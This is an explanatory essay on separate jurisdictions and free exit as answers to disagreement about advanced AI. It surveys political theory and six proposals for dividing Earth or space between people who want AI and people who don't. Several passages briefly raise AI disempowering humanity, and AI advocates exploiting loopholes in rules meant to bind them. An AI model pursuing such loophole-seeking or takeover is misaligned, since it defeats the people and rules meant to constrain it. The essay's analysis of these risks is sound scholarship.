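# Separate Jurisdictions and Free Exit as Answers to Disagreement about AI Governance

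## Disagreement about advanced AI and the idea of separate societies

People disagree about whether anyone should build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), how fast, and what such systems should be allowed to do. Most proposals for governing AI would apply one policy to everyone in a country or in the whole world. A smaller number would let groups with different views live under different rules, and let each person move between groups. Political theorists have debated such arrangements for decades, mostly in relation to religion, taxes and ways of life, and a few writers have since applied them to AI.

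Part of the disagreement is about values. Suppose machines could do nearly all the work, and make most of the decisions, safely and at little cost. One person would welcome the release from drudgery, while another would reject such a world even if every promise about it came true, because nothing people did would matter much any more. Evidence will not settle their disagreement, since they already agree on what that world would be like.

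Part of the disagreement about advanced AI is about facts. Two engineers may want the same future and still disagree about superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) because one puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a thousand and the other at one in three. Evidence could settle this in principle, though perhaps only after somebody has had to act.

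People who agree on all of that can still disagree about who has the right to decide. If a company in one country trains a system that will upend working life in another, that right might belong to the company's owners, to their government, or to everyone the system affects. Someone can welcome the technology and still think a few executives had no right to introduce it.

Any single rule on advanced AI will overrule some people. If 60 percent of a population wants the technology and 40 percent wants none of it, a vote only decides which group loses. A compromise such as a five-year delay does little for people who think the technology should not exist. Separate rules could give both groups what they want, at least where they disagree about how to live. Separate rules help less when the disagreement is about facts, such as how dangerous the technology is. If the people who are more worried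 about the danger are right, a border may protect nobody. People would also still disagree about who has the authority to decide, because someone has to draw the borders and police them.

A *jurisdiction* is a territory or membership body with its own binding rules and the power to enforce them. *Jurisdictional pluralism* is an arrangement in which groups with different views live under different rules instead of one common policy. *Free exit* is the right and practical ability to leave one jurisdiction and be admitted to another. The *common authority* is the body above the jurisdictions that enforces the few rules binding on all of them. In economics, a *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off, and a *spillover* is an effect of one jurisdiction's choices on people outside it.

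### Worlds that anyone may leave

The philosopher Robert Nozick gives the most abstract version of the idea in *A Framework for Utopia*, the last chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick starts from the fact that people differ. He lists many people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and Yogi Berra, and asks whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. He finds the idea incredible, so he looks for a definition of the best possible world that does not require everyone to want the same one.

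The definition rests on a thought experiment in which you imagine a world and the people in it, and it comes into being. Everyone there may stay or leave for a world they imagine themselves, and the inhabitants of that world may do the same. A world is *stable* if all its members choose to stay, which happens when none of them can imagine another world that they would rather live in and that they believe would last. Nozick calls a world that everyone may leave an "association", and one that some members may not leave an "east-berlin".

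No tyrant can rule a stable association, because the subjects would imagine the same world without the tyrant and move there. More generally, a stable association contains no smaller group whose members would all be better off in an association of their own, because such a group would secede. Nozick notes that this resembles what game theorists call the core, the set of outcomes that no coalition can improve on by leaving with its own resources. No Pareto improvement is possible on any outcome in the core.

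Similarly, an association admits a newcomer only if its members gain at least as much from the newcomer's presence as they give up. Since anyone can imagine any number of rival associations, these bid against one another until each person receives their full marginal contribution, as in a perfectly competitive labour market. This is harsh on people with little to offer, who can expect poor terms. Nozick softens this by observing that a member may gain much more from belonging than the others give up, because company and ordinary social life are very valuable to the member and require almost nothing from the neighbours.

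Without a further restriction, the model would let you imagine people who want above all to be your slaves, so Nozick forbids imagining a world in a way that logically implies its inhabitants most want to live there. He also does not prove that stable worlds exist. Suppose that a community of *n* people produces a total benefit of *n*² and divides it equally. Each member then gets *n*, so people are always better off in a larger community and keep leaving for bigger worlds without end.

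What corresponds to all this on Earth is a range of communities that people may join if the members will have them, reshape, and leave. Nozick calls that arrangement the framework, and lists the ways in which it falls short of the model:

- We cannot create the people we would like to live with, and there may be too few of them.
- Communities impinge on one another, which brings in foreign relations, self-defence and disputes that somebody must settle.
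- Finding out about other communities costs something, and so does moving.
- Some communities will try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives.

These gaps make it hard to judge a real community by whether people stay. Bader points out in *The framework for utopia* that stability proves success in the model, since people stay only because they can think of nothing better. But when moving is expensive, people may stay in a community they think second-rate because moving to a better one isn't worth the expense. Coercion has the same effect. So the fact that nobody leaves a real community doesn't show whether it is a utopia or its members are trapped. Bader also examines three arguments by which Nozick's framework might support a minimal state, one that does little beyond protecting people from force, theft and fraud, and finds all three inadequate. Nozick conceded that if we cannot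 meet all the model's conditions, meeting as many as possible might be worse than deliberately departing from it.

One of Nozick's arguments applies directly to disagreements about fact. Even if one kind of society were best for everyone, he says, we would still have to find out which. A planner can try to design it, or people can try out many communities, abandon or amend the ones they find defective, and copy the ones that work. Nozick calls the second method a filter and thinks it is much safer because people are so complicated. The argument is strong for AI in schools or courts, where one jurisdiction can learn from another's mistakes. But it depends on a failed experiment harming only the people who ran it and leaving others able to learn from it. The worried engineer fears an experiment that would harm the others too and leave them unable to learn anything.

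Nozick also asks who could support such a framework, and distinguishes three kinds of utopian. "Existential" utopians want their kind of community to exist for those who choose it. "Missionary" utopians hope to persuade everyone to join theirs. "Imperialistic" utopians are ready to force everyone into a single pattern, and will oppose the framework as long as anyone disagrees with them. The first two kinds are easy to find among people who want to live without advanced AI. The third label fits badly for someone who wants a worldwide ban because they fear a disaster that would reach them at home, even though they would impose one rule on everyone. That person may not care how others live, and is asking for protection from the effects of what others do.

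### How much the centre may do

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas reached a similar view by starting from religious conflict. *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) traces liberalism to the European wars of religion in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and credits the French thinker Pierre Bayle with a more generous doctrine of toleration than John Locke's. Kukathas thinks liberalism still faces the same problem. *Emilian Kavalski on The Liberal Archipelago* (2005) quotes his description of liberalism as a theory of "how the many can coexist". On this view, liberalism need not make people agree or make them liberal.

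The basic freedom in this theory is freedom of association, which is justified by conscience. People should not have to act against what they believe to be right, so they must be able to live with others who share their beliefs, under rules the group sets and enforces on its own members. Those who will not comply leave, or the group expels them. Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, explains the title's metaphor. The associations are islands, and the liberal society is the sea around them. The society counts as liberal because people can form islands and travel between them, even though life on a given island may be very strict.

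Kukathas gives the state a small role. He thinks it should not promote a set of values, and he treats political society as one association among many. Agenda Bookshop's description of his book *Liberal Archipelago* refers to "competing and overlapping jurisdictions", whereas other theories have a hierarchy of authorities. Kukathas also rejects the philosopher Will Kymlicka's view that the central authority should make groups teach their members about other ways to live. Kymlicka argues that a choice is hardly free if the chooser has never heard of an alternative. According to the *Mises Review*'s *The Inviolable Conscience* (2005), Kukathas replies that some people do not value that sort of autonomy and should be free not to. He holds that people who may leave are free even if they would lose a great deal by leaving, a claim that has prompted a long debate about what makes a right to leave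 real.

Kukathas himself has described a difficulty with such a limited central authority. *Two Constructions of Libertarianism* imagines two societies founded on the same principle, that nobody may start the use of force. In the Federation of Liberty, groups leave one another alone. Some groups hold members against their will or raise them in ignorance of anywhere else, and outsiders may not intervene. Members who escape will find shelter, since nobody has a duty to return them, but they have to escape first. In the Union of Liberty, every community must rest on the consent of its members, so someone must have final authority to define consent and liberty for everyone. A great many existing religious and traditional communities would not meet the requirement of consent.

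Any system that relies on free exit must decide whether to have someone enforce the right to leave. Without enforcement, some islands will be prisons, but a body that enforces the right has a power over every island that the islands did not all agree to. Nozick favored enforcement. His central authority would stop communities from invading one another, settle the conflicts they cannot settle peacefully, and uphold each person's right to leave. He admitted that even the last task gets complicated quickly, for example when people want to leave a community that paid for their training on the agreement that they would work there, or when they would leave behind a family or a criminal charge. He left the question of how to control an authority strong enough for the job to the existing literature on federations and checks and balances.

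The fullest list of tasks comes from a blog. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, writing on Slate Star Codex, in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), begins with a worry about the liberal rule that people may do as they like if they harm no one. Read strictly, the rule covers violence and theft and ignores the effect of, say, tobacco billboards on how many people smoke. Read loosely, it lets everyone claim that everyone else's habits damage society, and the old wars over virtue start again. Alexander's way out is a story in which a wizard reveals a chain of empty islands and gives a ship to any group big enough to found a colony. Conservative Christians, social justice activists and free-market purists all sail off and write their own charters. Over them stands a united government, UniGov, which has these jobs:

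1. It prevents war. Every community contributes to a military whose only purpose is to stop invasions.
2. It stops spillovers. Alexander's example is carbon emissions that threaten other islands; if the polluters refuse to cut them, UniGov uses force.
3. It lets each community decide how much information to admit from outside. Nobody may broadcast into a community that does not want it, or import televisions into one that has renounced them.
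4. It guarantees exit. Anyone can walk into a UniGov embassy and get a free ticket out, and a community that tries to prevent this faces destruction.
5. It protects children, through strict laws on child-rearing and a compulsory class in which a UniGov teacher describes the other communities and explains how to leave.
6. It provides somewhere to go. The capital admits everyone, and groups with enough support get a ship to found a new colony.
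7. It discourages people from using one community's tax-funded schools and then moving to a low-tax community. Such people pay extra tax, to the old community or to UniGov.

Alexander seems to understate UniGov's role when he says that it does "very very little" apart from the provisions on children and taxes. Kukathas would not allow the compulsory class, which also overrides the third task, since a community that may keep out every other message must let this one in. The second task could grow larger than all the rest. A body that can stop one island's carbon from harming another has some control over how every island heats its houses. If the danger came from an AI system, which people might copy or run in secret, the same power could require inspectors everywhere. How limited UniGov's role can stay depends on how much harm crosses borders, and its charter cannot fix that in advance.

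Alexander did not offer this as a plan. He notes that there is no empty archipelago and that people make little use of the exits they have. Americans can easily move between fifty states with different taxes, schools and gun laws, but hardly anybody does so for political reasons. He recommends small steps toward the archipelago, such as leaving odd voluntary communities in peace. David Chapman, who restates the idea in Meaningness' *Archipelago*, thinks the main ideological obstacle is universalism, the belief that meanings must be the same for everyone everywhere.

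### Choosing a town by moving

Economists had a more precise version of this idea before any of these philosophers wrote. In the 1950s Richard Musgrave and Paul Samuelson argued that no market could set the right level of spending on public goods, meaning goods such as defence that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. People have a reason to understate how much they want such a good, hoping that others will pay for it. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, replied that their argument holds for national governments but need not hold for local ones. A family that picks a suburb for its schools shows what it wants by moving there, as a shopper does by buying something.

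Tiebout's result depends on seven assumptions:

1. People are fully mobile and move to the community that best satisfies their preferences, which are fixed.
2. They know how communities differ in taxes and services, and they act on the differences.
3. There are many communities to choose from.
4. Jobs tie nobody to a place. Everyone might as well be living on dividends.
5. No community's services help or harm another community.
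6. For each package of services there is a best size of community, at which the cost per resident is lowest, because something such as land is in fixed supply.
7. Communities below their best size try to attract residents, those above it try to lose some, and those at it try to stay as they are.

The sixth assumption is more plausible than it looks. Tiebout imagines a town whose residents want enough beach for 13,000 people, which takes 500 yards, on a shore 600 yards long. Twice the population would need 1,000 yards, so the town cannot double, and latecomers must settle for the closest substitute elsewhere. Without some such limit, the theory would lead to the absurd result that every person is a separate municipality.

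An example with invented numbers shows where the gain comes from. Two towns, West and East, have 100 residents each. Across both towns, 100 people want schools that use AI tutors and 100 want human teachers only. Everyone pays 3 in tax for a school and values their preferred kind at 10 and the other kind at 4, so the net benefit is 7 for those who get their choice and 1 for those who don't. At the start, West has 60 supporters of AI tutors and 40 opponents, and East has the reverse. Each town follows its majority when it is free to choose.

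| Arrangement | People who get the school they prefer | Total net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| One rule for both towns | 100 of 200 | 800 |
| Each town chooses, nobody moves | 120 of 200 | 920 |
| Each town chooses, people move freely | 200 of 200 | 1,400 |

In the last row, 40 people have moved from each town to the other. The 80 movers gain 6 each and the 120 who stayed lose nothing, so the sorting is a Pareto improvement, provided that nobody minds what the other town teaches. Most of the gain comes from letting people change towns, which adds 480 to the total, compared with 120 from letting the towns choose for themselves.

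The example also shows how the result can fail. If moving lowers a person's payoff by 2, people still move and the total is 1,240. If it lowers the payoff by 7, nobody moves and the total stays at 920, yet both towns look settled. This is Bader's trap. Now suppose moving is free again but the fifth assumption doesn't hold, because the machines behind West's tutors give off fumes that drift into East and lower each resident's payoff there by *s*. The people of East now get 7 − *s*. Once *s* is greater than 6, they would do better to move to West and live under the rule they had wanted to escape. An observer who counted only the moves would conclude that they had come to favor AI tutors.

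Tiebout knew about both problems. He treated moving as the cost of registering a demand, and wrote that the higher this cost is, the worse the outcome. He also recognized spillovers, noting that a town gains if its neighbor sprays trees against Dutch elm disease and suffers if its neighbor has poor policing. He thought some merging of jurisdictions may be in order where such effects are large enough.

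*The Efficiency and Equity of Tiebout in the United States* (2006) compares Tiebout's theorem with the first welfare theorem of economics, which states that under ideal conditions competitive markets reach an outcome where no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Towns that waste money lose residents, as firms that waste money lose customers, and new towns can form to serve tastes that existing ones neglect. Both theorems also assume conditions that no real place meets, and neither addresses whether the people who start with the least end up with enough.

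The evidence that people choose where to live in this way is mixed. Tiebout could cite only a little research, which suggested that families knew more about local taxes and services than one might expect. Alexander's example of the fifty states suggests otherwise. These views may be compatible if most people do not need to compare places. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory*, which draws on a survey of more than 500 households, argues that a minority of well-informed movers may be enough to keep municipalities responsive, much as a few careful shoppers keep prices down for everyone else. This is encouraging for rubbish collection and school budgets, but it helps less with a choice between ways of life, where those who stay want something different from what the movers want.

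### Leaving and speaking up

The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the standard terms for this subject in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members of a failing organisation, or citizens of a badly run state, can leave (*exit*) or try to change it from inside by complaining, voting and organising (*voice*). Tiebout's towns rely on exit alone, while democracies rely mostly on voice.

The ability to leave a community and a say in how it is run can support each other, because a community has more reason to listen to people who can credibly threaten to leave. Alexander assumes this when he asks how long a community could go on oppressing people who can leave freely. For example, factory owners who lose workers to a nearby commune will eventually let the rest unionise.

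Hirschman worried that exit can also weaken voice. He had seen the Nigerian railways continue to perform badly as trucks took their freight, although competition should have forced them to improve. He attributed this to two things: the state covered the railways' losses, so managers had little reason to worry about lost revenue, and the customers who would have pressed hardest for improvement had switched to trucks.

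Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose the people most worried about it leave a jurisdiction that is building superintelligence and settle in an AI-free jurisdiction, one that bans advanced AI except possibly for AI that enforces the ban. They get the life they want, but the electorate they leave behind is keener on fast development, and there are fewer critics in its parliament and laboratories. This is arguably fair if the risks stay within that jurisdiction, since the people who bear them chose them. But if the risks cross the border, the emigrants are still exposed and no longer have a vote. A common authority could give them back some say over these risks, which is one more reason to expect it to grow.

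### Secession, federalism and private cities

Both critics and supporters tend to confuse jurisdictional pluralism with more familiar arrangements that resemble it. One contributor to *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, took the secession of California or Texas from the United States as a step toward Alexander's Archipelago. It would be a step in that direction because it would create two sets of rules where there had been one. But secession takes everyone in the territory along, including those who voted against it, and the new state may immediately close its border and answer to no higher authority. The theorists discussed here envision an individual right to leave and, in Nozick's and Alexander's versions, a body that upholds it.

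Federations come closer to jurisdictional pluralism. Their citizens can usually move between member states, which can differ considerably. Alexander offers Utah as a place where the United States already works a little like his islands. But an ordinary federal government pursues its own policies in many areas, and it can overrule its members even on matters that harm no other member. It could decide for all of them whether to allow advanced AI. Under jurisdictional pluralism, the central government would have to leave that choice to each jurisdiction unless it could show that one jurisdiction's choice was harming another or that a jurisdiction was preventing someone from leaving.

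Private cities, which a company or a group of landowners runs under its own contract with the residents, could be among the jurisdictions in such a system, as could the settlements at sea that Alexander mentions. But they do not form such a system on their own. A private city on land normally remains subject to the state that permits it, which can withdraw its permission. The owners also choose whom to admit, usually based on who can pay, whereas free exit requires that people who leave one place have another that will take them. Alexander gave UniGov's capital the duty to admit such people, while Nozick's associations have no such duty.

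## Proposals to let people choose a world with or without advanced AI

Alexander's archipelago needs a wizard to supply land, because Earth has no empty islands left. Some writers on AI think superintelligence could do the wizard's job by opening other galaxies to settlement and policing the borders between people who want advanced AI and people who don't. Six proposals of this kind appeared between 2017 and 2026, two in the same book and four online. They differ in what they divide, who may move, what they ban everywhere, who enforces the bans, and what they assume about the AI's safety.

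### Zones and sectors on Earth

The physicist Max Tegmark describes twelve possible futures in *Life 3.0* (2017) for readers to compare, and does not recommend any. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises each in a sentence or two. In two of the futures, people who disagree about technology can live in different places.

In the "libertarian utopia", humans, cyborgs, superintelligences and uploads (human minds running on computers) live in peace because everyone respects property rights. There are three kinds of zone. Machine zones contain robot factories and computing centres but no biological life. In mixed zones, people live alongside robots and human-machine hybrids. Human-only zones ban technologically enhanced people and machines as intelligent as people. Life there resembles life today, with less poverty and disease.

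People can move to a zone if they can afford a place there, and the main rule that binds everyone is respect for other people's property. It is unclear who would enforce this rule. Superintelligent machines in neighbouring zones could easily take land from the human-only zones, so the scenario depends on the machines respecting the humans' property.

In the "benevolent dictator" scenario, a single superintelligence governs the Earth and divides it into sectors, including ones for learning, art, pleasure, religion and traditional life. People may move between sectors whenever they like. Universal rules forbid harming others, making weapons and trying to build a rival superintelligence. Each sector adds its own rules, and someone who breaks one may choose between the local punishment and permanent banishment from that sector. The AI also teaches every child about the other sectors and the right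 to move to them.

This is close to Alexander's UniGov, and both include compulsory lessons. But a human government can lose an election or a war, whereas nobody could remove the AI. According to Conn's summary, everybody knows that the AI runs society and most people approve. People can leave a bad sector, but they cannot escape a bad dictator, because the same AI runs every sector.

In Tegmark's "gatekeeper" scenario, a superintelligence stops anyone from building another superintelligence and otherwise interferes with people as little as it can. Helper robots slightly less intelligent than humans are everywhere, but technological progress is stuck forever. The scenario has no separate zones, so this limit applies both to people who would welcome it and to people it would frustrate.

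### A galaxy without AI

A later proposal would confine something like the gatekeeper to one galaxy and let people choose whether to live under it. In *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world*, KH, a writer on the forum LessWrong, asks anyone who plans to let an AI improve itself to guarantee that every person now alive can go and live in a world without AGI. "Foom" is slang for a very fast rise in capability as AI systems build better AI systems, and AGI is artificial general intelligence, which can do the full range of human intellectual work.

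The proposal sets aside a galaxy where AGI is banned forever, except for the minimum AI needed to enforce the ban. People who choose to go there wake up on a planet as similar as possible to Earth before AGI. Its institutions have to work even though many of the people who ran them stayed behind. Nothing from the rest of the universe may affect this galaxy, and its inhabitants should probably be unable to see what happens elsewhere. KH suggests using the expansion of the universe, which eventually carries distant galaxies out of each other's sight. The settlers might have to stay frozen for a long time until the galaxy is isolated enough.

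The isolation also stops outsiders from intervening, even if the settlers waste the galaxy's resources, become fascists, run a vast torture operation or are about to kill themselves with engineered germs. The enforcing AI prevents only the disasters that would come from AI. KH gives the choice to "each current human", but the settlers' children would grow up with no way out and perhaps no knowledge of anywhere else. People on Kukathas's islands could at least leave by sea. The settlers' galaxy would be what Nozick calls an east-berlin, a world its inhabitants cannot leave. A way out would fix this but would also breach the isolation.

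The choice must be free of manipulation. KH proposes that AI influence people's thinking as little as possible before they are asked to choose, and that it reverse any manipulation that has already happened. Ideally, the AI would ask each person as they were before AGI. This condition is hard to meet, because someone who has relied on AI for ten years may be unable to say what they would have chosen without it, and a superintelligence that merely describes the options could influence the answer by its choice of words.

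The ban's exact scope is also hard to define. People might add artificial components to their brains until the components did most of the thinking, or run a human mind on a computer. KH would like humans to become vastly more intelligent, as long as they do it slowly and carefully, and doubts that anyone could write a ban in advance that allows this. The enforcing AI would therefore have to make many subtle judgements, and would probably have to stay more capable than the settlers forever. Their world would be free of AGI only in the sense that AI took no part in human life except to enforce the ban.

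KH considers several variants:

- The ban could last 100 or 1,000 years. Humanity could then turn to AI after much more thought, and the definition of AI would have to make sense only for that long.
- Each person could branch into two copies, one of which would move while the other stayed with AI.
- There could be many AI-free galaxies with different rules, or the settlers' resources could grow with their number.
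- The AIs could provide a few services, such as preventing unwanted deaths, supplying textbooks or protecting a democratic system. KH finds this frightening, because each service would greatly change human life before people had time to think about how to live with it.

The main proposal asks for very little. By KH's estimate there are about ten reachable galaxies for every living person, or roughly 80 billion in all. If a million people chose the AI-free world, an equal division would entitle them to ten million galaxies, and KH asks for one. KH also sets a minimum share for each living person, which is much smaller than an equal share. If *N* is the world population in 2025, each person should control at least 1/(1,000 × *N*) of all accessible resources. Together, everyone alive would then control at least

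*N* × 1/(1,000 × *N*) = 1/1,000

of everything. Each person's minimum is a thousandth of ten galaxies, which is a hundredth of a galaxy, so a group of 100 people could pool their shares and have a galaxy to themselves. KH would call any AI takeoff that left people with less than this a massive failure.

KH does not expect a fast takeoff to honour the request, even if the developers tried. KH thinks such a takeoff would produce alien AIs that disempower humanity, and gives less than a 1 percent chance that each living person ends up with the minimum share. KH thinks the most plausible route to that outcome is to ban AI and let humans grow more capable together. The proposal is mainly meant to make optimists think concretely about what they expect from a self-improving AI. Such an AI would have to protect something fragile for trillions of years, and pleasant behaviour in familiar situations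 is poor evidence that it could. Optimists who think the AI would treat humanity well should also think it could spare one galaxy in 80 billion.

This argument does not persuade everyone. KH acknowledges that some people would accept replacing humans with other minds, if those minds were happy or got what they wanted, and rejects their view without arguing against it. Others might say that a takeoff good enough to provide an AI-free galaxy would also provide something better. KH agrees that this is probably true but still recommends that developers keep the request in mind.

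### Shares of space for everyone

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead and three colleagues. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race each other to superintelligence, which delays it from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project calls this course "Plan A" and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

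Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, describes the plan in *Introducing Plan A*. In the mid-2030s, the two governments pause development at AIs about as capable as the most brilliant humans. They keep these AIs in guarded data centres and use them to work out how to make stronger systems safe. AI-driven industry may grow only in special economic zones that all parties monitor, which also keeps giant factories out of people's neighbourhoods. Once people are very sure that the AIs are safe, governments give them the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while humans continue to decide ordinary policy. Superintelligence comes later and helps to divide up space. The team put this last part in an epilogue and a supplement because it worried that a discussion of how to auction galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

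In the epilogue, everyone receives a claim to part of space. A reader on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, put each claim at about a ten-billionth of everything reachable, which would be around eight galaxies by KH's estimate. Owners may trade their claims, including for assets on Earth. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* objects to this trade and describes some other details. The supplement considers making people wait before they can sell, and releasing resources in stages, with a tenth now, a tenth in a century, a tenth in a millennium and so on. The epilogue also sets aside a tenth of all resources for people who have behaved altruistically. All of this assumes that property rights will survive superintelligence, an assumption that *On Owning Galaxies* attributes to a lack of imagination.

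Owners could build very different societies, subject to a short list of universal rights that includes freedom from slavery and torture. The supplement says that a superintelligence may need some reflection to find the exact limits of these rights, for example by working out which experiences count as negative. The supplement also suggests sending a "nightwatchman" superintelligence with every probe to stop colonists from seizing others' property. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops this idea.

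The list leaves out free exit. In an Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader noted that the scenario does not specify exit rights and suggested that someone might enforce them. Another asked what would stop religious believers from telling their AIs to keep them faithful, and expected the practice to spread as people imitated one another and competed to look devout. Nobody in such a settlement would want to leave, so it would pass Nozick's test of stability. But it would pass only because the AI kept its members' beliefs fixed, and a right to leave would not help people who could never want to use it.

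The reader who raised exit rights was less worried, and doubted that dogmatic settlers would keep the same dogma for more than a few thousand years. That doubt relies on history, but no past culture had a machine that could hold its members to their beliefs. The reader also argued that the obvious alternative to letting people live as they like is an all-out struggle over who controls the future, which is a good reason to tolerate settlements that outsiders dislike.

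In the same discussion of *AI 2040*, one of the scenario's authors replied to a related worry that the AIs might be philosophically competent enough to solve nearly all such problems. The epilogue's rules are therefore best read as examples of what the AIs might work out. The author also conceded that making AIs this competent may be very difficult, and wished the team had thought about it more carefully.

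*AI 2040* does not set aside an AI-free jurisdiction, though people who wanted one could presumably pool their claims to create one. They would still have a nightwatchman on board, just as KH's settlers would have an AI enforcing the ban.

### Near places for ordinary lives, distant ones for stranger aims

A *stratified utopia*, proposed in 2025, would give nearby resources to "mundane" values and distant resources to "exotic" ones. Many people want to raise children, have the respect of their friends and go to parties. These values are mundane, and people can satisfy them on or near Earth. Exotic values, such as creating as much happiness as possible, require enormous amounts of matter and time but could be pursued just as well in distant galaxies as in near ones. The same person may hold both kinds of values.

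A small bargaining model shows the gain. Let *x* be the share of nearby resources that goes to exotic values, and *y* the share of distant resources that goes to them. Suppose each side cares a hundred times as much about one kind of resource as about the other:

Mundane score = 100(1 − *x*) + (1 − *y*)

Exotic score = *x* + 100*y*

If each side gets half of everything, both score 50.5. If the mundane side takes everything nearby and the exotic side takes everything distant, both score 100, which is a Pareto improvement on the equal split. Two standard theories of bargaining lead to this division. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

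The gain depends on the two sides wanting different things. If both cared a hundred times as much about nearby resources as about distant ones, their scores would always add up to 101, and neither could gain without the other losing. This could happen with sacred places. Some people would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Temple on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, and others would mourn if someone destroyed the Al-Aqsa Mosque to make room for it. Giving one group a distant galaxy instead would not help much.

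The arrangement has ten levels, starting from Earth. On the innermost level, people still drive cars and have ordinary jobs, but there is no extreme poverty or factory farming. Farther out, people have better governments, then lives that last for centuries, then material abundance, then redesigned or mechanical bodies. Beyond these are virtual worlds and minds that are no longer human. The outermost level may contain no minds, only matter arranged to serve a purpose people today could not understand. Someone who wanted to live for centuries might have to leave Earth unless their neighbours had no objection.

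Firewalls would stop information about the outer levels from reaching the inner ones, so that people could live a traditional life without constantly comparing it with something grander. But people cannot ask to move somewhere they have never heard of, which was Kymlicka's complaint about closed communities. The proposed solution is to move people outward when they die, if they would agree after reflection. Those who believe that death should be final would stay dead. Another possibility is to copy people during their lives and send the copies outward. In both cases, someone else has to judge what the person would want, and that judgement replaces the choice to leave for anyone who knows nothing of the outer levels.

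The proposal doesn't say who would do this judging or maintain the firewalls, and it has no list of universal bans. Its proponent gives the whole arrangement about a 5 percent chance of coming about, by multiplying the chances of four conditions:

| Condition | Chance |
|---|---|
| Resources go to the values that care about them most | 75% |
| Mundane and exotic values have comparable influence when the division happens | 50% |
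| The two kinds of values still want different resources | 45% |
| The arrangement lasts | 30% |

The proponent admits that these numbers are guesses. The lowest is the chance that the arrangement lasts. A promise to people on Earth would mean little if more ambitious neighbours could later change their minds and take the planet.

### A separate utopia for each person

*The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) goes furthest in separating people, giving each person their own utopia. The name stands for "Extrapolated voLitions Yielding Separate Individualized Utopias for Mankind", where a person's extrapolated volition is what they would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Each person's AI advocate would work out that volition and build a utopia to match. Someone who dislikes advanced AI could presumably have a utopia with no visible AI, although an AI would have built it.

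A few baseline rules would apply everywhere, forbidding unwanted torture, "even if the torturer enjoys it", and the use of a utopia as a weapon against anyone else. AI systems would enforce the rules and might help people negotiate them at the start. People could use a "cosmic block" to hide their existence from some or all other utopias, apart from agreed checks on things like torture. Roko expects this separation to leave the enforcers little to do, since most crime happens between people who live near each other and hardly anyone pursues a vendetta across an ocean.

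Thomas Cederborg, a commenter on Roko's proposal, thinks it underestimates the advocates. Some people want to hurt others, and their advocates would be very clever AIs with the same aim. Only a set of rules would protect the victims, and such an AI could find loopholes that no human would notice. Cederborg compares this to building an AI that tries to escape and then relying on a box to hold it. Roko first answered that the enforcing AIs could be just as powerful as the advocates, but Cederborg had already assumed perfect enforcement. An AI that obeyed every rule could still do harm that the rules didn't cover. Roko then said that an advocate should not even know that the potential victim exists. That would stop attacks on a particular person, but only if the advocate never found out about them. Cederborg would prefer to give each person some influence over the preferences that other people's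 AIs adopt about that person.

Most people would not want to live alone, so their advocates would create other inhabitants for them. The rules require every new mind to consent enthusiastically to its creation, but an AI that designs a mind can design one that will consent. Nozick had to forbid this in his thought experiment. Roko admits that there is no neat boundary here, since many people would probably want a utopia in which they had the highest status, which requires others who are content with less. Roko suggests informed consent as the best test, perhaps with a check on how much of a created person's life is miserable.

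Roko suggests a way for people to stop something in another person's utopia. If someone uses resources on a computation, anyone else may block it by giving up an equal amount, and both amounts are destroyed. Since both sides would lose resources, they have a reason to negotiate first. Cederborg points out that this works badly when people need little. Suppose ten people with equal shares want only to live quietly. They can destroy the shares of nine people they dislike by giving up nine of their own ten, and live comfortably on the one that is left.

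### Keeping humanity together

People who value the unity of humanity may dislike a division even if it gives everyone what they asked for. A reader of *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* imagined humanity splitting into a million or a billion galaxies, according to exactly how much contact with AI each person wanted, and thought something valuable would be lost. The reader agreed that people who don't want to deal with AI need some protection from it, but also valued having other humans around, and hoped for something between perfect isolation and forcing everyone into the future against their will.

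How much unity a proposal sacrifices depends partly on how finely it divides people and how much contact it then allows. KH's main version makes only one division and keeps the settlers together, partly because, according to KH, people probably need one another to think and value things properly. ELYSIUM gives every person a separate world. Siblings in different sectors of Tegmark's dictatorship could have dinner together, but siblings on either side of KH's border could never exchange a letter. That isolation also protects the AI-free galaxy from outside influence. Copying people would let a family stay whole in both places if all its members agreed to be copied, but the two humanities would never meet.

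Giving the objector a galaxy would not help, because the objector wants other people to stay. The wish for unity is a good reason to allow visits and messages wherever they are safe, but a much weaker reason to keep people in a world they want to leave, especially if the objector could follow them.

All six proposals need extremely capable and trustworthy AI, even to keep other AI out. They could therefore settle disagreements about how to live with safe AI, but not the engineers' disagreement about whether anyone can build it safely.

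| Proposal | What it divides | Who may move | What it bans everywhere | Who enforces it | What it assumes about safe AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia (Tegmark) | Land on Earth, into machine, mixed and human-only zones | Anyone who can afford a place | Violating property rights | Unclear | Superintelligent machines respect human property |
| Benevolent dictator (Tegmark) | Earth, into specialised sectors | Everyone, at any time | Harming others, making weapons, building a rival superintelligence | One superintelligence | The dictator stays benevolent, since nobody can remove it |
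| AI-free galaxy (KH) | One galaxy from the rest of the universe | Every person now alive, with no way back | Nothing; AGI is banned only in that galaxy | An AI that does nothing else there | The AI keeps a narrow task forever; KH doubts that a fast takeoff would produce one |
| *AI 2040* epilogue | Space, into tradable claims for everyone | Not specified | Slavery, torture, seizing others' resources | Possibly a nightwatchman superintelligence on every probe | Years of research make AI safe before superintelligence arrives |
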